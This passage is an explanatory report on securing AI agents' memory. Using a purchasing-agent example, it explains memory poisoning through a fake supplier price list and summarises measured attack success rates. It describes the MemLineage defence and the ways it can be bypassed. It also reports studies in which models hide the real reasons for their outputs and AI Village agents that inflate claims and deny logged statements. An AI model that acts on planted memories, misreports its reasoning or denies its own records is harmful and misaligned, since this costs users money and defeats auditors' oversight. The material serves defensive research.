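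Agents that share files can also interfere with each other's work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents 20 related programming tasks. The teams used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When the agents divided the work among themselves, they edited the same file at once, overwrote each other's work and started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished. These teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. The self-organised teams were typically slower than a single agent, although they coped better when one member was slow.

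Mieczkowski and colleagues left fault tolerance and consensus to later work, so their study doesn't show how such teams handle a dishonest member. But agents that write to a shared memory store could overwrite each other's entries in the same way. The storage software should reject a change based on an outdated version, as MutMem does for retrieval weights.

### Leaving agreement to ordinary code

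These results support a simpler design, in which the models never have to agree on what anything means. Consensus, or a log with witnessed heads, keeps the evidence identical for everyone. Each agent can believe what it likes, but it can act only by submitting a request in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checks the request against the log. For a payment by the purchasing agent, it would check that:

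- the supplier is on the customer's approved list
- the amount matches a logged order
- nobody has already paid for that order
- the finance manager has signed any payment above the current limit

The customer, the vendor and the auditor can all run this code on the same log and must get the same answer. Fixed rules can therefore determine validity again, at least for actions. Shared errors among the models also do less harm, because no number of votes can replace the manager's signature. He and Yu accept part of this argument, since they keep conventional consensus for the evidence log and include fixed rules among their possible checks.

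Rules cover only what someone thought to write down. If a false note leads the agent to buy from supplier B for €13,100, the payment can pass every check and still cost the customer €1,300 more than necessary. A bug in the checking code would also affect every copy at once. But people can inspect and test a short program, and its mistakes are repeatable, so they are much easier to find than a model's.

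For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the simpler design seems clearly better. Nobody has yet shown that agreement on meaning works outside a single simulated run. Several models may still be useful for decisions that no rule can settle, such as whether supplier A is reliable. If they disagree, a person should look at the evidence before the agent places the order. Even when they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, and the payment should still pass the same checks.

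## When an authentic memory still misleads

Code that checks payments against the log can still approve a bad payment if the agent read a false fact and the recorder logged it accurately. Suppose an attacker publishes a file that looks like supplier A's new price list. The pump prices are correct, but the bank account listed belongs to the attacker.

1. The purchasing agent downloads the price list, and the recorder logs it.
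2. The agent writes a summary to its memory: "Supplier A: pumps €295 each, pay to the account ending 4471." The agent's software signs the entry.
3. That evening, the vendor signs a head that covers the entry, and the witnesses countersign it.
4. Six weeks later, the agent orders eight more pumps, retrieves the summary and pays €2,360 into the attacker's account.

Every integrity check passes. Nobody has altered the summary, and nobody has changed or deleted earlier log entries. The recorder missed nothing, and all the copies are complete and current. A retrieval receipt confirms that the agent received the summary, and replaying the vendor's code with the saved model replies produces the same payment. The payment also follows the rules. Supplier A is on the approved list, the amount matches an unpaid order, and the sum is too small to need the finance manager's signature.

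### What an agent's signature means

In an ordinary ledger, a valid signature is evidence that the holder of the key decided to make the payment. Even a person who was deceived into signing had a chance to refuse. An agent's software signs whatever the model writes, even if a sentence in a downloaded file caused the model to write it. The signature therefore shows which agent wrote an entry, but not that anyone responsible for the agent agreed with it. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes such an entry as properly signed, with content "the writer did not intend to endorse".

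Conventional software can keep data separate from commands. For instance, a database can treat whatever a customer types into a form purely as text. An agent receives its instructions and data in the same natural language (Mostafavi, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*), so the model may act on a sentence it should only have read.

### How often planted memories work

Researchers call this kind of attack memory poisoning. It needs only one successful write, because the agent later retrieves the entry as part of its own knowledge. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that current systems have no robust way to track where stored entries came from. When an agent condenses a long session, the summary instructions typically don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. In tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, attacks succeeded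 50.46% of the time on average. Filters that look for suspicious commands gave incomplete protection, since a false fact, such as the account number in the price list, can look like any other fact.

Storing a false entry doesn't mean the agent will act on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one malicious instruction to one tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in later sessions. They compared five memory systems, using the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

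| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs that acted on it in a later session | The same, with instructions tailored to the memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

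Having other material already in memory gave some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 sessions of unrelated conversation, the share of runs that acted on the instruction ranged from 0% with Letta to 45% with Memora.

The instruction also spread, because an agent that acted on it often recorded what it had done, and that record carried the instruction forward. With A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these records, and with the tailored instructions the figure was 63%. Deleting the original entry would therefore have left many copies in use. To remove them, an operator needs to know which entries came from which.

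### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records those connections and uses them to block risky actions. Each memory entry contains:

- its content and its writer
- hashes of the original source and of the prompt at the time of writing
- a trust level
- a list of parents, the entries that were in the prompt when the model wrote this one
- a weight between 0 and 1 for each parent, estimating how much it influenced the new entry
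- the time and a value used only once

These fields are all encoded in deterministic CBOR and signed with the writer's key, so nobody can change a trust level without invalidating the signature. A Merkle log holds a hash of each entry's identifier and signature. Deleting an entry adds a tombstone and leaves the original hash in the log.

Trust levels run from 0 to 3, and a higher number means less trust. Entries from the user have level 0. Web pages, outside documents and messages from agents on machines the operator doesn't control have level 3. Levels 1 and 2 are for trusted and untrusted derived memories. A derived memory c gets its level from its parents:

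trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is the weight of the link from parent p, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. In the example, the price list has level 3. If its link to the summary has a weight of 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the summary also gets level 3, even though the agent signed it. If the agent later uses the summary to write a payment plan, the plan inherits level 3 in the same way. Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives any number of steps, as long as every link along the way has a weight above τ.

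When the agent retrieves an entry, MemLineage checks its signature and inclusion proof, then puts it in the prompt between markers that show its trust level. The agent can still read an untrusted entry and use it to answer questions. A gate intervenes only when the agent requests a sensitive action, such as a payment, an email or a change to a file.

The gate looks at the trust levels of the entries behind the action's details. The operator can also specify which sources may supply each detail. For example, a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user may supply a payment's recipient, while an outside document may not. The gate can then do one of five things:

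- allow the action
- refuse it
- ask the user
- remove the untrusted entries from the prompt and have the agent try again
- replace only the unauthorised detail with a value from a trusted source

In the pump example, the gate would refuse the payment because the account number came from the price list. If the customer's own supplier records contained supplier A's real account number, the gate could substitute it, and supplier A would get paid.

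### Comparing signatures with lineage

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with no defence and with signatures and a Merkle log alone. They modelled three types of attack:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and Merkle log only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry under an unregistered key | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| A false entry arrives through a permitted route, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
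| The agent summarises an untrusted document and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The false price list belongs to the last type. These results come from a deterministic test program that sends fixed sequences of entries and doesn't call a real model. Each cell is a single yes or no, so the table shows that the software follows its own rules, but not how often attacks would succeed in practice.

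A smaller test with real models comes closer to the pump case. In one session, the model summarised an outside vendor document into memory. In the next, it saw only the summary and could send an email the attacker wanted sent. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent it in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither sent it, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. A third model, GPT-5.2, never tried to send it, with or without MemLineage.

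The researchers also used AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the attacker's payment in only one of six combinations of banking task and attack. The researchers then set up a deliberately permissive agent that treated records returned by its tools as trusted instructions. All six attacks succeeded against this agent both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none did with MemLineage.

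This result supports the gate more than the links between memories, because AgentDojo has no persistent memory. The researchers also took the trusted payment details from the benchmark's own answers. In real use, those details would have to come from an authenticated source, such as a bank's invoice records.

Blocking an attack doesn't complete the user's task. The permissive agent completed only two of the six tasks when the payment was refused, the same as with no defence. It completed four when the untrusted entries were removed and it tried again, but the gate blocked 31 calls because the agent kept repeating the request. It also completed four when trusted details were substituted, with four blocked calls.

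### When a link is too weak

The label on the price list reaches a later memory only if MemLineage estimates every link correctly. The simplest method gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1. This catches all influence from recorded parents, but it would also label a harmless note about delivery times untrusted just because the price list was in the same prompt. An agent that reads the web every day could end up with few trusted memories.

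A more selective method has another model score how much each parent influenced the new entry. Ouyang and Hou also propose estimating this influence from the attention values inside an openly available model, but haven't yet tested the idea.

To see how errors could build up, they scripted a judge whose scores fall at each step:

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

K is the number of steps from the original document. The first summary has K = 1, and a summary of that summary has K = 2.

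| Step K | Weight of the link | Label survives if τ = 0.10 | Label survives if τ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | No |

With a threshold of 0.30, the link no longer counts at the fifth step, because its weight is about 0.22. If the memory has no other strong parent, MemLineage treats it as fully trusted, and the agent can use the false account number again. An operator who tested only the first step might think the threshold was safe.

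Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of five steps. Their formula would allow any value below 0.216, and 0.10 is the highest value they tested under that limit. The 0.9 and 0.7 are also assumptions. A real judge scores each summary against its immediate source, so its scores may not fall steadily. A single low score anywhere in the chain is enough to lose the label.

An attacker could try to influence the judge through the text it is scoring. MemLineage passes that text to the judge as quoted data, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The agent's software could also fail to record a memory's parent. Operators can use stricter settings that block sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, but in the researchers' tests these settings also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had written directly.

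### What lineage leaves out

MemLineage assumes that nobody has compromised the machine it runs on, which holds the keys and assigns the first trust levels. That assumption is reasonable for a vendor defending its agent against outsiders. A customer who distrusts the vendor has less protection, because the vendor could label the price list as a trusted document before signing it. Witnessed heads would stop the vendor from changing the label later but wouldn't show that the original label was right. If the vendor gives every link a weight of 1, the auditor can recompute the derived labels from the original sources and the logged prompts. Scores from an AI judge are harder to check because the judge may answer differently next time.

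Lineage also doesn't establish whether a memory is true, since a web page may be right and a trusted employee may be wrong. A false memory can also influence a decision without supplying any of the payment's details. If a false note leads the agent to choose supplier B, the recipient and amount come from supplier B's genuine invoice, so the gate would presumably allow the payment. The operator could require approval for any change of supplier, but that rule would have to specify that an outside document can't justify the choice of supplier itself.

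### Whether the logged reasons are the real ones

An auditor investigating the payment might look for the agent's explanation in any reasoning text the recorder saved. Suppose the text contains "I used supplier A's account from the latest price list." The agent did write this, but something else may have determined its choice.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites 2025 experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are approximate, because three methods of classifying the responses in the same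 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Whether an authentic log misleads depends partly on which text the recorder saves. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint, the answer shown to the user omitted that acknowledgment 55.4% of the time, so a log of only the visible answers would miss it. Even the full reasoning may not show when the model made its decision. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine openly available models often kept writing out reasoning after they had internally settled on an answer.

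Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence into three models' reasoning that told them to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models included the item more than 99% of the time without the sentence, but only 7% to 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the wording. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often gave unrelated explanations. They disclosed the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was milder.

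Inserting text is artificial, so an agent's ordinary reasoning may be more informative than these results suggest. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. A purchasing agent may well need to write out its calculations to compare several quotes, but it can copy an account number without writing out any reasoning.

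Hao and colleagues' experiment also suggests a better test for the auditor, which is to change the input and see whether the action changes. The auditor could run the payment step 20 times with the summary in the prompt and 20 times without. If the agent paid the attacker's account in 19 runs with the summary and in none without it, the summary very probably caused the payment, whatever reason the agent gave. The auditor would need the logged prompt, access to the same version of the model, and a simulated payment tool so that no real money moved.

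### Records that nobody uses

The log in the pump example contains the price list, so someone could have compared the account number on the list with the one on an old invoice before the agent paid. But a person or an agent may not consult the log even when it is available.

The AI Village, a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest, gives AI agents shared goals, their own computers and a group chat. It now runs 27 agents for eight hours a day. Kozobarich observed in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents create exhaustive records but don't return to them. They write guides for new agents but don't direct new agents to them, and they relearn lessons they have already recorded. The agents can now search the Village's history, but they still don't do so routinely.

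The agents rely on short summaries of their own past. After 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory, and it condenses the memory when it gets too long. A doubtful conclusion can turn into a settled one in these summaries. In one project, the agents built a website for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Checking the original email at any point would have shown that this claim was wrong.

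Agents may also read a correct record and still reject it. During a game, one agent announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and later denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the first kept denying it, and some of the others couldn't find the message. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own records.

In another case, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them, because their logs showed that they had searched for it and discussed it. The logs were authentic, but they proved only that the agents had searched for it.

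The Village is a field project, not a controlled experiment, so these cases don't show how often such failures happen. They do suggest that an operator shouldn't let the agent decide when to consult the log. For payments, ordinary code can compare the new account with the one on the supplier's last paid invoice and stop the payment if they differ. A person can then phone the supplier, using a number that didn't come from the price list.
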